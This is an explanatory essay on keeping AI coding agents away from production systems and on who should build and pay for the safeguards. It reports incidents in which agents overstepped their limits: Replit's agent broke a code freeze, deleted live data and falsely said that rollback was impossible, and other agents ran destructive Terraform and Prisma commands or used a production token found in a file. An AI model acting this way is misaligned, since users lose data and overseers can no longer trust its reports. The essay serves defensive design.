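Agents do much of their work on software and data that no customer depends on yet, where a mistake does little harm if it doesn't spread. Software teams keep development and production in separate environments, each with its own programs, databases and settings. People and agents write and test changes in the development environment, while the production environment serves real users.

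The separation holds if nothing an agent does in development can change anything in production. An agent can directly change a production resource *p*, such as a database, only if

reach(*p*) ∧ write(*p*),

which means that the agent can connect to *p* and has a credential that lets it make changes there. It can also change *p* indirectly if another program meets both conditions and carries out what the agent wrote. The program that publishes new versions of an app usually does.

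### Four kinds of separation

| What differs | Example | What an agent may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Names | `staging.example.com` and `example.com` | Anything, if both addresses use the same database |
| Data | Two databases | Change the production database, if it has the credential |
| Credentials | Production rejects the development password | Use a production credential that it finds elsewhere |
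| Networks | Development machines can't connect to the production database | Delete that database through the hosting company's public API |

Only the last two affect the conditions in the formula. Different names are signifiers, which may help a model choose the right database but don't stop it from changing the wrong one. In *Tools Give Models Hands*, petermccannstrain uses the term "environment-as-label" for a setup in which one credential works in both staging and production. The hosting company Northflank also warns that if staging's API key can write to production, the two environments are still one trust zone.

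Separate data is necessary but not sufficient. Without it, every change in development is also a change in production, whatever credentials the agent has.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service where users describe an app and an agent builds it. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's instruction file told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, but this too was only an instruction to the agent.

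During the freeze, the agent ran a query that made the database look empty. It then ran `npm run db:push`, a command that typically makes a database's tables match the definitions in the code. SaaStr says the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, so the agent could reach the live data without special access. SaaStr says it had never imagined the databases were the same.

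The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that the rollback worked. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, but The Stack points out that Replit's public quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses database changes. If the deletion had returned an undo context like the one Gyawali and colleagues propose, neither Lemkin nor the agent would have had to find that guide.

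Accounts differ on how much the data mattered. SaaStr calls it "live business data", and Fortune describes a live company database. Heise reports that the data was real but belonged to a demo app, and The Stack calls "production" a grand term for a pet project. Fast Company, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, describes a database of executive contacts and says the incident was not a catastrophic software failure. The loss was probably smaller than the headlines implied, but a business with paying customers could also have used a single database for both development and production.

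Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and reported that the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that users of such services had no way to enforce one. A provider could enforce a freeze by making the agent's credentials read-only until a person lifts the freeze.

### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible" (SFist, 2025). Within days, the company began giving apps separate development and production databases. Using one database for both had made changes simpler to deploy, according to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit engineering post.

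Replit's *Development and production databases* and Replit's *Data recovery* describe the current arrangement:

| | Development database | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's access | Can read and change it | Can read a replica but change nothing |
| Editing data by hand | Allowed | Allowed after the user turns on editing |
| Changes to tables and columns | Take effect directly | Take effect when the user publishes the app |
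| Recovery | Roll back to a checkpoint | Restore to a chosen moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on the plan |

`DATABASE_URL` points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent remembering which database is which. In the forum post *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user describes an agent that gave wrong advice about the two databases even though the project's notes explained the difference. The agent had been writing only to the development database, so the live data was safe.

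Restoring the production database doesn't restore the app's code, so a user who needs both must also roll the code back to a matching checkpoint and publish it again.

The separation has gaps. Replit's documentation explains how to check whether an older app uses the same database for development and production. It also says that Replit's database tool shows only databases that Replit manages. If a user stores the connection string for an outside production database where the agent's programs can read it, Replit's separation doesn't protect that database.

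### How a harmful change can still reach production

Replit's agent can't change the production database directly, but publishing applies the agent's structural changes to it. Suppose the agent renames the column `email` to `billing_email` in a development database with three test customers. Comparing the two databases shows only that one column is missing and another is new, so the agent could have renamed the column or deleted it and added a different one. Replit asks the user which happened. If the user doesn't confirm the rename, publishing deletes the old column and every real customer's email address in it.

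Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. These steps help only if the user understands what they are approving. In *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer*, a user reports that during publishing, Replit proposed dropping the `idempotency_key` column from three tables, though the app needed it to prevent duplicate transactions. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, another user had 84 tables in development and 71 in production. A setting was supposed to turn off automatic database changes, but a dialog about the differences appeared anyway, and the user couldn't tell whether clicking "Submit" would alter the live database.

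Deployments on other hosts can also destroy production data. In June 2026, a Railway customer found that every table in a production database was gone except the one that tracks changes to the database's structure. Railway's automated reply identifies the likely cause as a destructive change or reset triggered by a deployment that day (*Production Postgres database only shows _prisma_migrations*, 2026).

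A publishing service could soft-delete dropped columns, as other services do with records, so that the addresses can still be recovered if the user misreads the rename question.

### Two later deletions

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs data-engineering courses. He had been using Terraform, the infrastructure program described in the section on previews, through the coding agent Claude Code. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how it happened:

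1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added a new website to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had left the state file, Terraform's record of the resources it manages, on his old computer. Terraform therefore began to create everything again, and had made some duplicates before he stopped it.
3. While Claude was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied over an archive of the old project. Claude unpacked it without his noticing, which replaced the current state file with the one that listed the production systems.
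4. Claude proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev let it run, and Terraform destroyed production.

The database held two and a half years of coursework, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Its automatic snapshots disappeared with it, but AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file by itself only created duplicates. Production was at risk once the real file returned, because Claude had access to both the new site and the course platform. With a credential limited to the new site's resources, `destroy` would have failed when it reached the course database.

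Grigorev says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had separate development and production databases, but managed both in one Terraform project. He thinks separate AWS accounts would have made the deletion technically impossible, but considers them too much overhead for one person. Instead, he gave the new site its own Terraform project, turned on deletion protection and stored backups outside the database. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He acknowledges that someone can turn off deletion protection from the command line, which makes it weaker than a separate account.

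In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a website's live database. According to the Russian news site SecurityLab, the agent was using Prisma, a toolkit for managing a database's structure. Prisma can work out structural changes using a "shadow" database, which it first wipes. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the shadow database, which wiped all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Two of them disappeared entirely because the project's outdated migration files didn't mention them. The site was a personal project, and the developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources.

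The word "diff" suggests a comparison that changes nothing, which is another reason not to classify tools by their names. A diff tool that wipes databases could protect its users by wiping only those that contain a marker it wrote when it created them. It would then refuse to wipe a live database, whatever the caller labeled it.

The three incidents had different separations in place:

| Deletion | Names | Data | Credentials that can write |
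|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Different | Shared | Shared |
| Terraform, February 2026 | Different | Separate | Shared |
| Prisma, July 2026 | The command labeled production as disposable | The agent worked on live data | The agent had production access |

No network barrier stopped the agent in any of these cases. A network barrier might not have helped in the Terraform case, because Terraform deletes a database by calling the cloud provider's API, not by connecting to the database.

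### Copies that are safe to damage

Developers often give agents production access because test data is too simple to reveal real problems. A database branch provides realistic data without that access. Neon, a database company whose branches Replit has used, creates them by copy-on-write. A new branch shares the original's stored data, and the system stores only later changes separately, so a branch is quick to create even for a large database. Changes an agent makes on the branch, such as deleting every invoice, don't affect production.

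The agent shouldn't create the branch itself if the credential needed to create it can also delete production. The harness or the hosting service can create the branch and give the agent a connection that works only on that branch.

A branch also copies customers' personal details. Grigorev's nightly backup script, for example, lets him start a local database with real student submissions, which any agent on his computer might then read. An invoice service could mask the details before giving the agent access:

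```sql
UPDATE customers SET
  name  = 'Customer ' || id,
  email = 'customer' || id || '@example.com',
  iban  = NULL;
```

Each customer keeps the same number, so the invoices still match. Masking columns like this misses names in free-text notes, which the service has to remove or replace separately. Masking can also hide the bug the agent is looking for, if the cause is an unusual character in a customer's name. If the agent can rewind the branch to before the masking, it can recover the original values, so it should get a fresh copy without that history.

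### Credentials the agent never holds

The production credential should exist only where production programs run and in the service that publishes changes, so it should not be in old configuration files or command histories that the agent can read. The PocketOS agent, for example, found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

A builder can test this separation by running a script in the agent's environment that tries every credential it can find on a harmless production write, such as updating a record kept for this purpose. Every attempt should fail. The builder needs to repeat the test regularly, because one production connection string pasted into that environment is enough to break the separation.

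### Promotion as a separate operation

Promotion moves a tested change from development to production. For code, this can mean replacing the old version with the new one. In Replit, "Promote" is the publishing stage in which the new version starts serving the app's address.

Neon points out that code merges cleanly because it consists of text files, but databases do not merge cleanly. If an agent works on a copy of a database for two days while customers add orders to the original, replacing the original with the copy would erase those orders. The publishing service therefore has to promote the instructions for the change, known as a migration, to production instead of the changed data.

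For the invoice service, the agent could write any migration and test it on a branch. The publishing service would then run it on a fresh copy of production and report which columns and how many values the migration would remove. A person would approve that result out of band. The service would then save a snapshot, check that the migration is the one the person approved, and apply it with a credential that the agent never sees, so the agent can't promote a change itself.

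Grigorev considered sending production changes through an automated pipeline, but decided that approving his own requests would be overkill. That makes sense for changes he writes himself. When an agent writes them, the agent is the requester and he is a separate approver, even in a one-person company. He now reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, which achieves much the same separation by hand.

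### Work that exists only in production

Suppose one customer's invoices show the wrong tax, and the error doesn't occur with test data. An agent can usually investigate with production logs, a read-only replica or a database branch taken at the time of the error. It can then fix the code in development and promote the fix. A replica can lag behind production, so an agent that checks it too soon after an order is placed may wrongly conclude that the order is missing.

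A copy of production can't reproduce every fault. Some occur only under heavy traffic, when two customers act at the same moment, or when a connection to an outside company stalls. For these faults, the provider can offer narrow production tools, such as `restart_tax_sync(customer_id)`. Issuing a general database credential for the emergency would remove the separation just when people are in a hurry. If no narrow tool fits, the explicit, temporary authorization with a full audit trail that SaaStr recommends is a reasonable fallback, provided the service ends the access automatically.

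Correcting the wrong invoices also requires changing live data. The agent can write the correction and test it on a branch, then submit it for promotion like any other change. If a user instead pastes the agent's statement into the production database, it runs with the user's broader permissions and bypasses the separation, no matter how careful the agent was.

### Email and payments in test mode

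An app with a separate development database can still call production services. If the development environment contains real email addresses and a working key for the email service, an agent testing payment reminders will send those reminders to real customers. Masking the addresses prevents this particular mistake, but the development environment also needs its own key, which the email service should accept only for test messages.

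A separate test key is safer than a `test: true` argument because a caller can omit the argument but can't turn a test key into a live one. If a service has no test mode, the builder can replace it in development with a program that records each message without sending it, and can block connections to the real service.

Test modes also behave differently from the real service. A simulated payment may succeed instantly where a real bank might take two days, ask the customer for a fingerprint or refuse the card. A simulated email never lands in a spam folder. An agent can therefore pass every test with code that marks invoices as paid too early. The builder can make the test service imitate delays and refusals, but can only learn how the real service behaves by using it. The first live run should be small enough to inspect and correct, such as one reminder to the company's own address or a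 €1 charge to its own card. The service can enforce that limit until a person raises it.

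## Who should own the safeguards

In most of the accidents described so far, several parties could each have prevented the loss. PocketOS would have kept its database if Railway's API had delayed the deletion, if Cursor had blocked the request, if the model had paused for confirmation, or if Crane had kept the token where no agent could read it. When people argue about which of them should "own" a safeguard, they may be asking who can enforce it, who can do so with the least effort, or who should pay for the loss when it is missing.

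The party best placed to provide a safeguard may not be the one that bears the loss without it. Only an invoice service can guarantee that callers can restore a deleted invoice within 30 days. Its customers could protect themselves by copying every invoice each night, but a thousand customers would then be doing work that the service could do once. If neither the service nor the customer keeps copies, the contract may still leave the customer with the loss.

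### The case for tool providers

A provider can find out what its tool does, while an agent builder usually has only the schema. For example, an invoice service's developers can check in the code whether `delete_invoice` also cancels payment reminders. Trofimov and Novikov point out that booking a flight is a single call for the agent but a workflow for the company that carries it out, with steps the caller never sees.

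Providers can't know every consequence of using their tools. Railway could know that deleting a volume would make its backups unavailable, but not that people would arrive the next morning to collect rental cars. Builders can also write their own descriptions of a tool's effects, and the agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov compared rely on such descriptions. But each builder has to write one for every tool and revise it whenever the provider changes something, so the provider can know the effects with the least effort.

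A builder cannot provide every guarantee, however much it knows. Suppose agents from two companies publish conflicting versions of a shared price list, both starting from the same earlier version, and nobody can withdraw a list once it is published. Neither harness receives the other agent's calls, so neither can prevent the conflict. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that such calls need a mediator to put them in order, and the service that receives both is the natural mediator.

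One fix by a provider protects every agent that uses its API. When Railway made `volumeDelete` wait 48 hours, the change covered every caller of that operation, including agents that Railway had never heard of. Without it, every maker of a coding agent would have had to learn about the operation and block it. But a provider's mistake, such as leaving out an undo, also exposes all its customers at once.

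A provider's checks also hold when an agent bypasses the intended client. Railway had already built a safer route for agents, an MCP server that Abdelwahab describes as having a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens that are never stored on the user's disk, and a consent page where the user picks which projects the agent may access. He writes that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". But the agent that deleted PocketOS's volume never used that server. It found a token in a file and called the API directly, so only a check that applied to both routes could have stopped it.

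The argument fails when no provider can change the tool. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and destroyed the files one by one by moving them to a folder that didn't exist. Millions of scripts depend on these ordinary file commands, so nobody is likely to redesign them for agents. The builder could have saved a copy of the files first. Vanlightly doubts that the agent should attempt the repair, because it still has the same wrong information about the files that led it to destroy them.

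### The case for agent builders

The agent builder's harness has access to the conversation, but the service doesn't. If the bookkeeper wrote "delete the duplicates but leave anything from March", only the harness can compare a proposed deletion with that instruction. A second model doing the comparison can still misread the instruction, as the agent did when it chose the wrong invoice. Only the bookkeeper knows for certain what they meant, so the harness's main advantage is that it can be used to check with them.

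The harness can also ask for approval in context. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy does this. Reading files needs no approval, while editing them needs approval that lasts for one session. Before running a complicated command, the agent explains it in plain language. If the user has approved a command for fetching documentation and a later version also writes a file, the harness can ask again. A service that received only one of the resulting requests couldn't explain how it fits into the task. These prompts protect only people who use that harness and read them.

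Builders can also judge combinations of tools, such as the flight and hotel that together exceeded the travel budget. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, limits agents built into purchased software to the vendor's own products by default, because the vendor may not have tested them across several systems. But a harness has access only to its own agent's calls. If two agents in different harnesses spend from one account, the bank is better placed to notice their combined spending.

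How much freedom an agent should have also depends on the company. Dayos, which builds agents for business software, scored its IT tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments. Dayos can judge the severity of a mistake and its own staffing better than any software vendor could, but it depends on the vendors to make changes reversible.

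Finally, builders object that a provider's safeguards burden ordinary automation, such as the deployment scripts that relied on Railway's API. This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve everything, but a much weaker one against soft deletion, version checks and idempotency keys, which don't make a script wait for a person.

### Model developers and customers

A model developer can improve an agent's behavior in every deployment at once, even with tools whose providers have taken no precautions. Models differ widely, as the almost fivefold range in unauthorized changes on office tasks showed. In Li's benchmark, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates when checking could establish what had happened, but the tool's interface accounted for 81% when it couldn't. Training can therefore prevent many accidents, but no developer can guarantee that an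 agent won't delete a particular invoice. The developer also doesn't choose which tools or credentials the agent gets.

The customer can decide what an agent may do, and knows which data the business must not lose. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. No tool provider or model developer could have chosen the right cap. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the credential's limits.

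But customers can choose only from the permissions a provider offers, and they may not understand the choice. Abdelwahab says Railway's users now have a much wider range of experience than the users it designed the platform for. A provider that leaves them to pick the right token is relying on the people who know least about what each token can do.

### Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. When several parties could each have prevented an accident, he argued, the loss should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". If precautions by party *i* cost *aᵢ* and leave expected losses of *Lᵢ*, this is the party with the smallest *aᵢ* + *Lᵢ*.

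Suppose a thousand companies let agents use the invoice service, and mistaken deletions cost them €400,000 a year in total. With some invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Precaution | Yearly cost of the precaution | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| The service keeps deleted invoices for 30 days | €50,000 | €40,000 | €90,000 |
| Each company's agent builder copies invoices before deleting them | €300,000 | €40,000 | €340,000 |
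| The service requires a person's approval for every deletion | €500,000 | €100,000 | €600,000 |

The service can provide an undo more easily than any other party, but its other option, requiring approval for every deletion, is a greater burden than the accidents. Whether providers or builders are the cheapest cost avoider therefore depends on the safeguard.

Some safeguards, such as idempotency keys, require work from both the provider and the builder. If either one had to pay for every duplicate charge, the other would have less reason to do its part.

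Calabresi's rule gives the cheapest cost avoider a reason to act only if that party expects to pay for the harm. In the PocketOS case, some of the cost fell on car rental companies, which had no control over Railway's API, the agent's tools or Crane's token. Railway still changed its API within days, so bad publicity can sometimes give a company the same reason to act as liability would.

### The end-to-end argument

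Computer scientists have a similar debate about where in a system to put a function. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark (1984) consider copying a file from one computer to another. Even if the network delivers every message perfectly, a faulty disk or program at either end can still damage the file. The two computers therefore have to compare the copy with the original. Once they do, perfect delivery by the network can make the transfer faster but doesn't make the copy any more certain to be correct. More generally, they argue that if a function needs knowledge that only the endpoints have, the layers between them can't provide it completely.

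Saltzer, Reed and Clark warn that it takes care to identify the ends, and with agents, the ends depend on the property being guaranteed. The checks therefore don't all belong in the agent, even if one treats the agent as the application and a tool as a lower-level service. For "nobody deletes a sent invoice", the relevant end is the service's database, which holds the invoice's status. The model, the harness and the MCP client all lie between the bookkeeper and that database. Their checks can catch mistakes early, but the service has to provide the guarantee. For "the whole trip costs less than €1,500", no single seller has the information, so the check belongs where the bookings come together, usually in the harness. For "this is what the bookkeeper wanted", the end is the bookkeeper.

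Duplicate requests are one of the paper's examples. A network can discard copies of a message that it created itself, but if a person gets no answer and sends the same request again, the network treats it as a new message. An agent that retries a charge creates the same problem, which is why idempotency keys involve both the client and the server.

### Blame after the PocketOS deletion

Crane blamed "systemic failures" at the vendors Cursor and Railway, and according to Computing he blamed Railway more. His post ended by demanding stricter confirmations, tokens with narrower scopes, proper backups, simple recovery, and guardrails for agents. A hosting company can meet the first four demands regardless of which agent its customers use.

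*Bad Vibes* (2026), a critic's point-by-point reply, largely agrees that tokens should have narrower scopes, but asks what stopped Crane from building the scoping into his own backend. He could have written a small program that held the Railway token and passed on only requests to add or remove web domains. That would have worked as long as the agent couldn't read the token. But every Railway customer would need such a program, whereas Railway could offer narrow tokens to all of them.

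The critic also objects that a scoped token wouldn't stop a model from doing damage within its scope. That is true, but a token that could only manage domains couldn't have deleted a database. Some of Railway's other customers also hold Crane responsible. One reply in sungkhum's forum thread suggests that people will be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file, though other replies ask Railway for narrower tokens.

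Abdelwahab accepts part of the blame for the broad token, but his list of token types only partly answers Crane's complaint. Account, workspace and project tokens limit *where* a caller can act. Only OAuth, which Railway designed for third-party apps, has permissions that limit *what* the caller can do. A project token for managing production's web domains might therefore still have been able to delete production's database.

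Railway was right that Crane could have kept the token away from the agent, and Crane was right that Railway could have made the deletion recoverable. Railway's fix would have been more valuable because it would also have helped after a mistaken call with any other cause, such as a bug in a script.

### Amazon's account of the Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. It affected one of the company's two regions in mainland China, according to TechRadar, and a Gizmodo report listed in the AI Incident Database says it lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the Financial Times's claim that the agent decided to delete and re-create the environment it was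 working on.

Amazon disputes this explanation. It attributes the outage to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that by default Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action. A senior AWS employee, quoted by The Decoder, said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The employee described at least two resulting outages, calling them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the report of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false.

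The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did, the outage required both a bad decision by the agent and a role that permitted it. Amazon's remark about other tools and manual actions amounts to the replace-the-caller test. It shows that the access controls lacked a safeguard, but not that the agent's decision played no part. There are also reasons to doubt both sides, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

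Amazon ran the service, built the agent, Kiro, and employed the engineer, so it couldn't pass the cost of prevention to anyone else. The safeguard it named was mandatory peer review for production access, which works outside the agent. This is some evidence of where a company puts a safeguard when it bears all the costs, although Amazon also had a commercial reason not to single out Kiro. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

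### What the law requires

US law covered mistakes in automated transactions long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, is in force in nearly every US state. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one state's version of its section 10. Under this section, a bookkeeper who orders 100 boxes of paper from a supplier's automated system but meant to order 10 can cancel the order if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must tell the supplier promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the paper, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't remove this right by contract.

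According to the drafters' commentary, the rule gives the party behind the automated system a reason to build in safeguards, such as a confirmation screen. This is close to Calabresi's idea, because the seller can add one screen for all its customers. But the rule covers only errors by individuals. If the bookkeeper's own AI agent turns 10 boxes into 100, the commentary treats this as a system error, and ordinary contract law, including the law of mistake, usually decides who bears the loss. The act also attributes what a person's electronic agent does to that person, so the customer starts out bound by the order.

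Businesses have another option under Section 10. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, a supplier and an agent builder's customer could agree that both will check each order against a preview.

The EU's E-Commerce Directive (2000) puts a similar duty on online sellers, who must give customers effective technical means to identify and correct input errors before placing an order. Businesses can agree among themselves to drop this requirement, and it doesn't apply to contracts made entirely by email. The directive was written for people filling in forms, and it doesn't settle whether a correction page is enough when the customer's agent orders through an API and never opens the page. A preview call would give the agent the same chance to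 find and correct errors before ordering.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), addresses who pays. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. An injured person can claim for lost or corrupted data, but only if they didn't use the data for professional purposes. A family whose photos an agent deleted might therefore have a claim, but PocketOS could not claim under this directive for its booking records.

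If a defective tool makes an agent defective, both manufacturers can be liable, and the injured person can recover the full amount from either. The agent's manufacturer is liable for a defective tool only if it integrated the tool or consented to the connection. It probably meets that condition if it approved the tool for its own catalog, but may not if a user connected an unknown MCP server. The tool's manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the agent's design.

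Neither company can exclude liability in its terms of service or reduce what it owes an injured person by pointing to a third party's mistake, though the injured person's own fault can reduce the payment. A larger manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can agree in advance not to recover the compensation from that company.

Courts will have to decide whether a tool without an undo is defective. The test is whether the tool provides the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. A provider that advertises its API to agent builders will struggle to argue that it didn't foresee calls from agents.

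The EU's AI Act sets out who must give information and help, but leaves compensation to other laws. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, uses "provider" for the company that puts an AI system on the market, here the agent builder. If the system is high-risk, the builder and its suppliers of tools, services or components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the suppliers will give. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this is meant to let the builder meet its own obligations under the act.

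An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness would generally fall under this rule, so the company that supplies its credit-check tool would need such an agreement. The rule wouldn't cover an ordinary invoice agent. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source license are exempt. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the obligations now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

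### Singapore's guidance

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and IMDA updated it in May and June. Under this guidance, organizations that deploy agents and the people who oversee the agents are accountable for what the agents do. IMDA includes "tooling providers" in its supply-chain diagram but leaves their obligations to contracts. It advises organizations to ask outside suppliers for features such as narrowly scoped API keys and logs of tool calls. If a supplier doesn't offer them, IMDA advises looking for an alternative or giving the agent a smaller job.

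IMDA prefers fixed rules to instructions in prompts, and recommends access controls at the tool layer that keep an agent from calling forbidden tools. It also recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, and refusing them by default when nobody can be reached to approve them. The deploying organization is therefore accountable for safeguards that in some cases only its suppliers can build. A large bank can insist on these safeguards in a contract, but a company the size of PocketOS can usually only choose another supplier.

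### Who can guarantee each safeguard

A guarantee in this table must pass the replace-the-caller test, except that a builder's guarantee covers only calls made through its own harness. Most of the remaining disputes arise because one party can enforce a safeguard but another would bear the burden of it.

| Safeguard | Who can guarantee it | What others have to do | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing calls that break a rule about a record | Tool provider | The builder passes the reason on to the user | No |
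| Restoring deleted or overwritten records | Tool provider | The customer keeps a separate backup | No |
| Carrying out a repeated request only once | Tool provider, if the caller reuses the key | The builder saves the key and sends it again | No |
| Tying a change to its preview | Tool provider | The builder compares the preview with the conversation | No |
| Declaring a tool's effects accurately | Tool provider | The builder decides which providers to trust | Yes: whether clients should rely on a mere hint |
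| Requiring a person's approval for a sensitive operation | Tool provider, through a channel the agent can't write to | The builder relays the request and the customer reads it | Yes: which operations justify interrupting scripts |
| Offering narrow credentials | Tool provider | The customer asks for them | No |
| Giving the agent only a narrow credential | Customer, if the provider offers one | The provider makes the narrow choice the easy one | Yes: PocketOS and Kiro |
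| Saving files before an agent runs shell commands | Agent builder, within its harness | The customer keeps a backup the agent can't reach | No |
| Enforcing limits across several services | Agent builder, within its harness | Providers offer quotes and holds | Yes: who covers spending by several agents |
| Matching an action to what the user meant | Nobody | The builder asks and the user answers | Yes: how often to ask |
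| Making fewer mistaken calls | Nobody | The model developer trains and tests for it | Yes: how far better models can replace other safeguards |
| Compensating people for a loss | Whoever the law or a contract makes liable | Courts interpret the new EU rules | Yes: especially for business data |
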